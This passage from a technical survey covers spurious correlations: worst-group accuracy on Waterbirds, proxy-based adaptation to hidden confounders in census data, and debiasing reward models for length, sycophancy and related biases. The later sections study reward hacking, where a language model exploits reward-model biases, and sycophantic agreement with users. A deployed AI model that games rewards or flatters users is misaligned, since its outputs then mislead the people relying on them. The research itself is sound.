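| Color | 75%, 85% | 75% | 40% |
| Color | 85%, 75% | 85% | 57% |

XRM helps when the stable feature is harder to learn than the spurious one and hurts when it is easier. The first and last rows have statistically identical training data, as do the middle two, so a developer could not tell from the data which method to use. Pezeshki and colleagues recommend XRM for problems where the developer wants the model to ignore whatever it learns fastest.

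The other methods make different assumptions. Luo and colleagues assume that images with the same background end up in the same cluster, but acknowledge that a small cluster may instead reflect something harmless, such as a bird's pose. Wang and colleagues prove that images with a low margin tend to be mismatched if the stable and spurious parts of the features are distinct enough. Their median split is also crude for Waterbirds, because even if all 240 mismatched images fell into the low half, they would make up only 10% of it.

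### Accuracy in every group is not invariance

A model that is counterfactually invariant to the background gives the same output for a bird whatever background someone pastes it onto. Worst-group accuracy does not measure this, because it compares different birds on different backgrounds.

Suppose a model classifies 90% of the birds in each group correctly. It might misclassify the same 10% of birds on both backgrounds, so that changing a bird's background would never change the decision. Or it might misclassify one 10% on land and a different 10% on water, so that changing the background would change the decision for 20% of birds. Worst-group accuracy is 90% in both cases.

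High worst-group accuracy limits how many decisions can change when birds are moved to the other background, which independence alone could not do in the example with two binary variables. If worst-group accuracy is 92.9% and the birds on the two backgrounds are otherwise alike, moving them can change at most 14.2% of decisions. But this limit covers only the final decision. A model could become much less confident about every waterbird on land without changing any decisions, and it would still violate the definition of counterfactual invariance.

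The limit also applies only to the backgrounds in the test set, which are oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest. A model could treat these alike and still react to snow or a city street.

A good score also does not guarantee that a group's accuracy will hold for a different mix of birds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the rare group, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

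Waterbirds would allow a much more direct test. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) notes that the data include each bird's exact outline. A developer can paste the same bird onto another background, as Sagawa and colleagues did to create the images, and count how often the prediction changes. Unlike the generated X-rays, these counterfactuals do not depend on a model's prediction of what else would have been different.

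## Census records: recovering a hidden common cause from a proxy

A good model for Waterbirds ignores the background, but a model should account for a hidden variable when the best prediction depends on it. Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, using records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In their main example, a model uses features such as education and marital status to predict whether a person has a job. The researchers hide each person's disability status. In the training data, 5% of people have a disability, compared with 95% in the test data.

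The hidden variable C, disability, is a common cause of the input and the label because it can affect both how much schooling people get and whether they find work. The analyst wants predictions to take disability into account here, so C is not a spurious factor. In a hiring tool, the analyst might instead want predictions to ignore disability, and would then need the invariance methods described earlier.

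### A prediction that depends on the population

The best prediction for a record x is an average over the hidden groups:

P(Y | x) = Σ_c P(C = c | x) × P(Y | x, C = c).

Suppose people with a certain record have a 30% chance of having a job if they have a disability and an 80% chance if they don't. If half of the people with this record have a disability, the best estimate of the chance that one of them has a job is 55%. In a population where nearly all of them have a disability, the best estimate is close to 30%.

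Prashant and colleagues assume that only the sizes of the groups change between populations. The chances of 30% and 80% stay the same, and so does the distribution of records within each group. Every group in the new data must also appear in the training data.

No fixed rule can be best in both populations. The same problem arose with the product reviews that mentioned price, where a change in the mix of products reversed the best rule. Veitch and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming additive effects. Prashant and colleagues instead try to infer the hidden groups and adapt to their new sizes.

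### What a proxy can reveal

Their method needs a proxy, S, for each training example. For disability, the proxies are whether a person has public health insurance and whether they live independently. The developer does not use the proxy directly as a record of C, as Veitch and colleagues did with star ratings, but uses it to estimate the probability of each value of C for each record. This requires three assumptions:

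1. S ⊥ X | C. Among people with the same disability status, the rest of the record says nothing about insurance or living arrangements.
2. The matrix of probabilities P(S = s | C = c) has a rank equal to the number of values of C. This means that no group's proxy distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. With two groups, the proxy only has to be distributed differently in each.
3. The groups overlap only weakly. For each value c, some record x has P(C = c | x) ≥ h, where h is greater than one half.

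The independence assumption is doubtful here. Americans can also qualify for public insurance through low income or old age, so education probably predicts insurance even among people without a disability. The groups the method finds might then partly reflect poverty.

An example shows why the method needs weak overlap. Suppose the share of people with public insurance varies from 20% to 60%, depending on the record. At least two explanations fit:

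| | Insured, without a disability | Insured, with a disability | Chance of a disability, depending on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 20% | 60% | 0–100% |
| Explanation B | 0% | 100% | 20–60% |

No number of records and proxies could distinguish these explanations. But if some records make a disability certain and others rule it out, so that h = 1, only explanation A is possible.

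Prashant and colleagues prove a bound for values of h below 1. Take any two explanations that fit the same data and satisfy the assumptions. Once we match up their groups, their values of P(C = c | x) differ by at most a constant times

(1 − h) / (2h − 1).

The proof starts from the fact that each record's proxy distribution is a mixture of the groups' proxy distributions. Two explanations that produce the same mixtures must be related by a matrix. Weak overlap forces this matrix to be close to one that only renames the groups.

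With two groups and h above 0.75, the proof gives a constant of 1. The explanations can then differ by at most 5.6 percentage points if h is 0.95, and 33 points if h is 0.8. As h approaches one half, the bound grows without limit and becomes uninformative.

Prashant and colleagues argue that h approaches 1 as the number of features grows, if each feature adds enough information about C. But Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* that if the hidden group could always be determined from the input, the best predictor would be the same in both populations, and ordinary training would be enough. The method is therefore most useful when a person's group is clear from some records but uncertain from many others.

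### Training the model and adapting it

Training has two stages. The first uses an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a neural network that turns a record into a probability for each value of C. The decoder is a table of the probabilities P(S = s | C = c). Together they predict the proxy:

P(S = s | x) = Σ_c P(C = c | x) × P(S = s | C = c).

Many combinations of encoder and decoder can predict the proxy equally well, so training also penalizes the decoder if the proxy probabilities in any group are very uneven. In the example above, this penalty favors explanation A over explanation B. Prashant and colleagues prove that the true table has the lowest penalty if h = 1. If explanation B were true, the penalty would wrongly favor A.

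The developer does not have to know the number of groups. Training starts with one group and adds more until predictions of the proxy on held-out data stop improving.

The second stage trains a *mixture of experts*, a model with a separate predictor for each value of C. The experts share all their layers except the last. The model averages the experts' predictions, weighting them by the encoder's probabilities.

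The developer then needs a batch of records from the new population, but no labels or proxies for them. The method first estimates the new group sizes. Suppose the encoder classifies 80% of people with a disability and 10% of other people as having one. These rates stay the same in the new population because the distribution of records within each group does not change. If the encoder classifies 76.5% of the new population as having a disability, the true share must be 95%, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.765.

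The method then reweights the encoder's probabilities:

P_new(C = c | x) ∝ P(C = c | x) × P_new(C = c) / P(C = c).

Take a record for which the encoder gave a 0.5 probability of disability. The share of people with a disability has risen from 5% to 95%, so the weight for disability is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the weight for no disability is 1/19. The new probability is

(0.5 × 19) / (0.5 × 19 + 0.5 / 19) ≈ 0.997.

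With the earlier chances of 30% and 80%, the estimated chance of having a job falls from 55% to about 30%, even though the record is unchanged. The experts do not need to be retrained.

### Results with real and synthetic proxies

Prashant and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with three methods that look for a single robust predictor: IRM, group DRO and VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between groups. These three received the true value of C for every training example. The table shows accuracy after the group sizes changed, with the best of the three in each row:

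| Label | Hidden variable | Proxy | Ordinary training | Best of the three, given C | Proxy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Three groups | Simulated | 48.4% | 52.3% | 89.6% |
| Has a job | Disability | Insurance and living arrangements | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Has public health insurance | Age above or below average | Synthetic, matches C 80% of the time | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
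| Commutes for over 20 minutes | New York or California | Synthetic, matches C 95% of the time | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |

Only the employment task uses proxies from the census records. For the other two census tasks, the researchers generated a proxy from the true value of C. By construction, such a proxy is independent of the input given C, so these results cannot show what happens when the independence assumption fails.

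The gain with real proxies is smaller. The method beat VREx on employment by only 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the variation between VREx's own runs. Its advantage in ranking people was clearer. It gave a random person with a job a higher score than a random person without one 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the three. These figures don't measure whether the groups it found matched disability status.

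Knowing which source each example came from can also replace the proxy if the sources differ only in their group sizes, and then only one source needs labels. In one test, researchers trained models to predict income on data mostly from California and tested them on data mostly from Puerto Rico. Accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 80.5% for ordinary training. For predicting whether people had moved in the past year, accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 75.5%.

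### Why the true hidden variable did not help

IRM, group DRO and VREx had better information about C during training than the proxy method, but they used it to find one predictor for all groups. In the simulated data, a high value of one feature makes the label more likely to be 1 in one group and less likely in the other two. A single predictor must either ignore this feature or make errors in some groups, and it cannot adjust when the group sizes change.

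On the commuting task, group DRO and VREx ranked people no better than chance. They had probably learned to give everyone the same score.

Knowing C is valuable to a model that can adapt to it. In a simulation by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, one group grew from 10% to 90% of the population. The scores use the same ranking measure as the employment results:

| Method | Score in the new population |
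|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 |
| Adapting, with C hidden | 0.81 |
| Adapting, with C recorded in training | 0.92 |
| Training on labeled data from the new population | 0.92 |

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden common causes also explain why ordinary training often beats invariance methods on real tabular data. On benchmarks on topics such as food stamps and hospital readmission, an ordinary neural network averaged 73.3% accuracy on new sources, compared with 72.3% for Group DRO, 64.9% for IRM and 63.1% for VREx. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, since the benchmarks do not record the supposed causes. The averages also come from randomly chosen settings, which may disadvantage methods that are sensitive to their penalty weight.

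In the paper's simulation, a hidden cause reverses the apparent relationship between the input and the label. The label rises with the input within each source, but sources with higher inputs have lower labels, so a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. IRM, group DRO and VREx made similar errors. Adding a proxy for the hidden cause as an ordinary input improved predictions.

### Methods that need more data

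Two earlier approaches do not assume weak overlap, but they need more variables or more sources.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues require a *concept* as well as a proxy. A concept is a recorded variable that carries all of the direct influence between input and label. In a hospital, the input might be raw measurements, the label a disease, and the concept a physician's summary. The hidden variable might be the patient's income, with the region where they live as its proxy. Once the summary and income are known, the raw measurements must give no further information about the disease. The researchers acknowledge that such assumptions are typically untestable because nobody observes the hidden variable.

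Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid estimating the hidden groups at all. They look for a *bridge function*, which links the proxy to the label in the same way in every population. Consider people with identical records in three states:

| | Have public insurance | Have a job |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 24% | 75% |
| State 2 | 52% | 40% |
| New state | 56% | ? |

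If disability has two values and only its frequency differs between states, both columns change in proportion to that frequency, so the states lie on a straight line. Between the first two states, each extra percentage point of insurance goes with 1.25 fewer points of employment, which gives a prediction of 35% for the new state. The developer does not need to estimate how many people have a disability.

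This requires that the new data include the proxy and that there be at least as many labeled sources as C has values. If C is continuous, no finite number of sources is enough in general. One labeled source is enough if a concept is recorded in both populations.

| Method | Labeled sources | Proxy needed in new data? | Concept needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prashant and colleagues | One | No | No |
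| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | One | No | In training |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | One | Yes | In training and new data |
| Tsai and colleagues, with several sources | At least as many as C has values | Yes | No |

Tsai and colleagues tested both versions on chest X-rays, after changing how the patient's sex was associated with the diagnosis. Age served as the proxy, and the text of the radiologist's report as the concept. The version that used the concept recovered much of the performance of a model trained on the new population. The version that used two sources did only slightly better than ordinary training on the pooled data. The researchers suggest that the sources may have been too few or too similar.

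In the comparison by Prashant and colleagues, the version with several sources scored 68.9% on employment. But they gave it random noise instead of the source labels it needs, so the score is weak evidence of how well it works with suitable data.

### Proxies that cannot tell groups apart

Some recent work uses proxies to estimate the effects of interventions rather than to predict labels. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) estimates these effects in a new population, and *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) allows images as proxies.

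In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) return to prediction and consider proxies that have the same distribution for several values of C. For example, insurance might be equally common among blind and deaf people even if their employment rates differ. Their method treats such values as one class and requires sources that mix the classes in sufficiently different ways. It still fails if the differences that matter for the label lie within a single class. The method also selects which examples an expert should provide a proxy for, and uses a few labels from the new population.

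Rahiminasab and colleagues tested Prashant and colleagues' method on simulated data with a continuous hidden variable, which violates the method's assumption of distinct groups. At the largest shift, its squared error was 0.47, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training with a few labels from the new population and 0.22 for Rahiminasab and colleagues' own method. Ordinary training also had a lower error than Prashant and colleagues' method at each of the four smaller shifts, although the few new labels gave it an advantage.

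## Reward models for language models: named and unnamed biases

The census example had one hidden variable with a few values. The responses of a language model can differ in countless ways that should not affect how good we judge them to be, and developers have names for only some of these. The judge is often a reward model, a language model retrained to give a score to any response. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Training adjusts the scores r₁ and r₂ so that

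P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

fits the recorded choices. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly, or have it write N responses and keep the best one (best-of-N).

If annotators tend to choose longer responses, the reward model will learn to favor length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that they do. A rule that favors the longer response reproduces about 57% of human choices in two large data sets. Annotators also favor responses that match the user's beliefs and dislike expressions of uncertainty. These preferences can be slight, but a language model trained to maximize the reward model's score will exaggerate them.

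An annotator may choose a response because it is longer, so in reward modeling the spurious factor can influence the label itself. In most of the earlier problems, the labels were right and the spurious factor was only associated with them.

### Penalties for biases with names

Wang, Zhao and colleagues apply counterfactual invariance to reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025). The input X is a prompt with a response, and Z is a feature such as length. They note that counterfactual responses are hard to produce, since cutting a response from 100 words to 50 means deciding what to leave out. They therefore use the same marginal and conditional penalties that were used for the product reviews.

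In their causal graph, the response and Z each directly affect the annotator's preference. The problem is therefore in the causal direction, without selection, so the marginal penalty is the right one. They also test the conditional penalty, which their graph does not justify. Here, it compares chosen responses with each other and rejected responses with each other.

For length, the researchers sort responses into bins and add up the differences between every pair of bins. The table shows their measurements of three other biases and the results of training a language model with each reward model. Values closer to zero are better.

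| Bias | Record of Z | Measure | No penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Whether the response starts with "Yes, you are right." | Prompts for which all 50 sampled responses contain the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Concept | Whether a Yelp review mentions price | Shift toward predicting a positive review | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | Which of 60 demographic groups the text mentions | Average effect of gender, race and age on decisions | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

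The results for length appear only as plots. Both penalties produced better responses than an ordinary reward model with a fixed deduction for length, and stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter responses higher.

The conditional penalty's success against agreement makes sense given how the researchers built the data. They added the phrase to the chosen response 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20% of the time. The preference therefore affected where the phrase appeared, which is the reverse of the causal direction in their graph, so the conditional penalty is the right one.

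The measure may also exaggerate the improvement. A prompt counts only if all 50 responses contain the phrase. If each response had a 97% chance of containing it, only about a fifth of prompts would count, so the phrase could still have been common when the result was 19.8%. The user in these prompts suggests the correct answer, so the test measures the use of a phrase rather than agreement with false claims.

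Neither penalty was best in every case. On film reviews that mentioned one of the recorded concepts, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy from 72–76% to 56–61%, while the marginal penalty raised it to 86–89%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, as we saw with the two binary variables.

Correcting for length also requires choosing which responses to compare. A request for an essay and a question about a capital city call for responses of different lengths, so the prompt is a common cause of a response's length and its content. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction, applied after training, on five reward models. Across all prompts in one test set, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and the average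 correlation within prompts became stronger than before the correction. Wang and colleagues also pool responses to different prompts in their penalties, so their method could have the same problem.

### Measuring a bias by rewriting twice

Before correcting a bias, a developer needs to know how large it is. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measure a bias by having GPT-4o rewrite each response with instructions to change only one attribute. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses would not isolate the effect of length, because the responses may also differ in other ways.

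The difficulty is that GPT-4o changes other things anyway. To show this, the researchers added typos to film reviews that start with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but typos should. One review went through these steps:

| Version | Starts with a vowel? | Typos? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

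GPT-4o corrected the typos in the first rewrite without being asked, so comparing the original with that rewrite makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because both have corrected spelling. RATE therefore rewrites every response twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and averages the difference in reward between the two rewrites.

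Reber and colleagues prove that this average converges to the true average effect under two assumptions:

1. The unintended changes have the same distribution in both directions.
2. They add to or subtract from the score by an amount that does not depend on the attribute or on the rest of the response.

The first assumption is plausible for typos but less so for length. A rewriter may add caveats when it lengthens a response and remove them when it shortens one. The second rewrite would not cancel that difference, so the estimate would combine the effects of length and caveats. The researchers present their theorem only as proof that the method can work in some situations.

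Using two rewrites worked in the two experiments where the researchers knew roughly what the answer should be. In one, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as they added typos to more words, while the estimates from one rewrite and from simple averages moved further from zero. In the other, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier in data where they had made long reviews more often positive. Simple averages were badly wrong, the estimate from one rewrite was slightly wrong, and the estimate from two rewrites was again near zero.

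RATE found a much smaller effect of length in leading reward models than simple averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. One of these models was developed to correct another's biases, including length. By RATE's estimate, it improved less than it seemed to and may have started to penalize complexity.

As with the two coins, an average effect of zero would not establish counterfactual invariance. Looking at individual responses would not establish it either, because the unintended changes in the two rewrites cancel only on average.

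More recent measurements suggest that length bias no longer always favors long responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models on math problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer more than twice as long. A model without length bias would prefer the two correct answers to the incorrect one equally often. All five models deviated. An older one favored long answers, while several of the newest penalized them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. Each long answer was a single rewrite, though, so changes other than length may explain part of the difference.

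All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt.

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that does not require a record of Z for the original training data. The developer writes pairs of responses with and without the bias, finds the average difference between their internal features in the reward model, and removes that direction from the features. This reduced biases related to length, expressed doubt and the position of an answer. It did not work well for biases toward agreeing with the user or toward particular language models' styles, which seem to involve more than one simple direction.

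### Naming the qualities that should count

These methods can correct only biases that somebody has named. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid this by naming the qualities that *should* affect the score. Their method, Crome, builds extra training pairs in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five qualities that matter for a response, such as accuracy and completeness.
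2. For each quality, it rewrites a rejected response to improve that quality, or a chosen response to worsen it. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The researchers take pairs of responses, attach an unrelated question to both, and label them a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

The loss for a tie is lowest when both responses get the same score. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original 60,000 pairs.

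They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds responses taken from other prompts. RewardBench is a standard test of reward models, and reWordBench changes its texts in ways that mostly keep their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding spaces around punctuation. These are the accuracies of one kind of reward model, built on Gemma-2-9B:

| Training method | Held-out pairs from the original data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
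|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome was slightly worse on data like its original training pairs and clearly better on the other two tests. A model that relies less on spurious features would be expected to show this pattern, although Crome may also have learned more about quality from the extra pairs. Most of the gain on RewardBench came from questions about safety and reasoning. With a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench was only 1.1 points.

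Srivastava and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the pairs in step 2. If a rewrite changes one quality but no spurious feature, such as length or format, then those features cannot help predict which version is better. In a simplified model, the error in estimating how much each quality matters grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features, so there can be many of them without the error growing much.

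The argument assumes that the qualities do not influence the spurious features, but the researchers introduced the unrelated questions because such influence exists. For example, making a response more complete usually makes it longer. The longer version then gets the preferred label, so the pairs in step 2 could strengthen a length bias.

### When edited examples can replace a record of Z

Wang and Veitch prove what edited examples would have to be like to guarantee invariance. They call an edit t *label-preserving* if it does only what a change in Z could have done. Formally, for each X(z), there must be a value z′ such that

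t(X(z)) = X(z′).

Brightening an eye photograph is label-preserving, but erasing a damaged blood vessel is not.

Their Theorem 9 applies to sources that differ only in a common cause of Z and the label, as with the clinics. Suppose all the edits are label-preserving, and together they produce the input under every possible value of Z. The developer then obtains the most accurate invariant predictor in either of two ways:

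1. By training on the edited examples, if the association is purely spurious.
2. By training on the original examples while forcing the model to represent each one and all its edited versions identically.

The reason for invariance is clearest in the second case, where the edits turn X(z) into every X(z′), because a predictor that treats all of these versions identically is counterfactually invariant by definition. Neither case requires a record of Z, and the theorem holds for all three of Wang and Veitch's causal structures. They call such editing the gold standard but consider it impossible in general, because nobody can list every value of an unknown factor.

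Reward models do not quite fit the theorem's setting, which requires that Z not cause the label. If annotators favor length, lengthening a response could change the recorded preference without improving the response. "Label-preserving" must then mean preserving true quality, and the developer has to supply a label, such as a tie, instead of keeping the annotator's.

The pairs in Crome's second step are not label-preserving, and are not meant to be, since they change the quality of the response. The unrelated questions do not satisfy the definition either, because they change the prompt and leave the responses as they were. Suppose a reward model computes

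score = relevance × (quality + bonus for length).

With an unrelated question, both responses have zero relevance, so both score zero, which satisfies the tie. With the real question, the longer response still gets its bonus. Srivastava and colleagues explain that these ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A model that learned exactly this rule would still be biased toward bullet points in every relevant response.

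Another version of Crome comes closer to what the theorem requires. It rewrites the rejected response to match the chosen response's content while keeping its own style, then labels the rewritten and chosen responses a tie. If the rewriting were perfect, each pair would show the same content under two values of Z, but the researchers found that the content did not match perfectly. The pairs also cover only some of the possible styles, and the tie loss encourages equal scores without forcing them.

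This version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. This fits the theorem, because reWordBench more directly tests whether scores stay stable under irrelevant changes. Both versions did better than training on the quality pairs alone.

### Whether the rewriting model shares the bias

In Crome, Gemini chooses the qualities and writes the new versions. If Gemini counts a polished style as a quality, the reward model will learn to count it too, and the tie labels may not correct this.

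In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the list of qualities includes accuracy, completeness, clarity and format. Including format is reasonable because the user requested a table, but elsewhere the researchers class formatting as spurious. Whether a feature is relevant can depend on the prompt, and a language model decides this for each one.

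Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, in place of Gemini. Accuracy was 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, above RRM but below the results with Gemini. The method therefore does not depend on one particular model, though Google developed both models and they could share a bias. In another test, GPT-4 rated responses chosen by Crome better than those chosen by an ordinary reward model in 45% of comparisons and worse in 22%, with the rest tied. This result is not conclusive, because language models used as judges also tend to favor long responses.

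*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives direct evidence that a language model can pass on a bias despite instructions to avoid it. Google's Gemma compared responses according to Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users regardless of the truth). A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices nevertheless gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see and correct this because their reward model adds up weighted scores for named behaviors, but they would have had no weight to inspect for an unnamed bias.

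Fixed rules can edit responses without a language model. *DynaCF* (2026) uses simple substitutions and other rules to change surface features while keeping the main content. Such rules do not inherit a rewriter's preferences, but they can change only the features that somebody thought to include.

### Finding biases that nobody has named

Several methods from 2026 search for unnamed biases so that developers can handle them like named ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's preferences and tests them with counterfactual responses. From 50 pairs, it identified six possible biases, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training on data built from these explanations improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general performance.

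Ravuru and Srivastava applied their search for shortcuts to RewardBench2, a newer preference dataset. It found that preference was associated with length, formatting and apologetic refusals, none of which they had specified in advance. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal multiplied a response's odds of being preferred by 161. This association need not be spurious, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

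Some named biases are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters, and the number of paragraphs by counting paragraph breaks. Agreement with the user is harder to measure because a response can agree without using any particular phrase.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead trains a reward model to split its internal features into two parts, one that predicts preferences and one from which training removes information about the reward. This objective alone cannot identify a bias that the annotators share. If they favor length, length predicts their preferences, and nothing in the objective would move it to the second part.

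### One bias in place of another

Removing a named bias can also make an unnamed one worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a strong reward model and subtracted a charge for each token in a response. They compared no charge with the highest one:

| | No charge | Highest charge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
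| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Expressions of doubt add length, and reward models already tend to score them lower. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that score and response length would have missed these problems.

A fixed length penalty lowers the scores of longer responses even when the reward model had no length bias to begin with, so it does not achieve invariance to length. Some of the harm may come from this overcorrection. But invariance to length would not rule out the same harm, because it does not limit how much a reward model favors confidence.

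Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect such a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Their proof constructs four cases with the same test responses, scores and correction, but a different starting language model in each. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, merely replaces the bias in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The fixed test gives the same result in all four cases because it contains none of the responses that the trained models would write.

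A tester can distinguish the four cases by comparing responses from models trained with and without the correction, if they measure the responses' true quality and every other spurious feature of interest. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies, and none reported enough to do this. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The comparison would still miss a shift toward a feature that nobody has named, although a fall in quality could be a sign that something had gone wrong.
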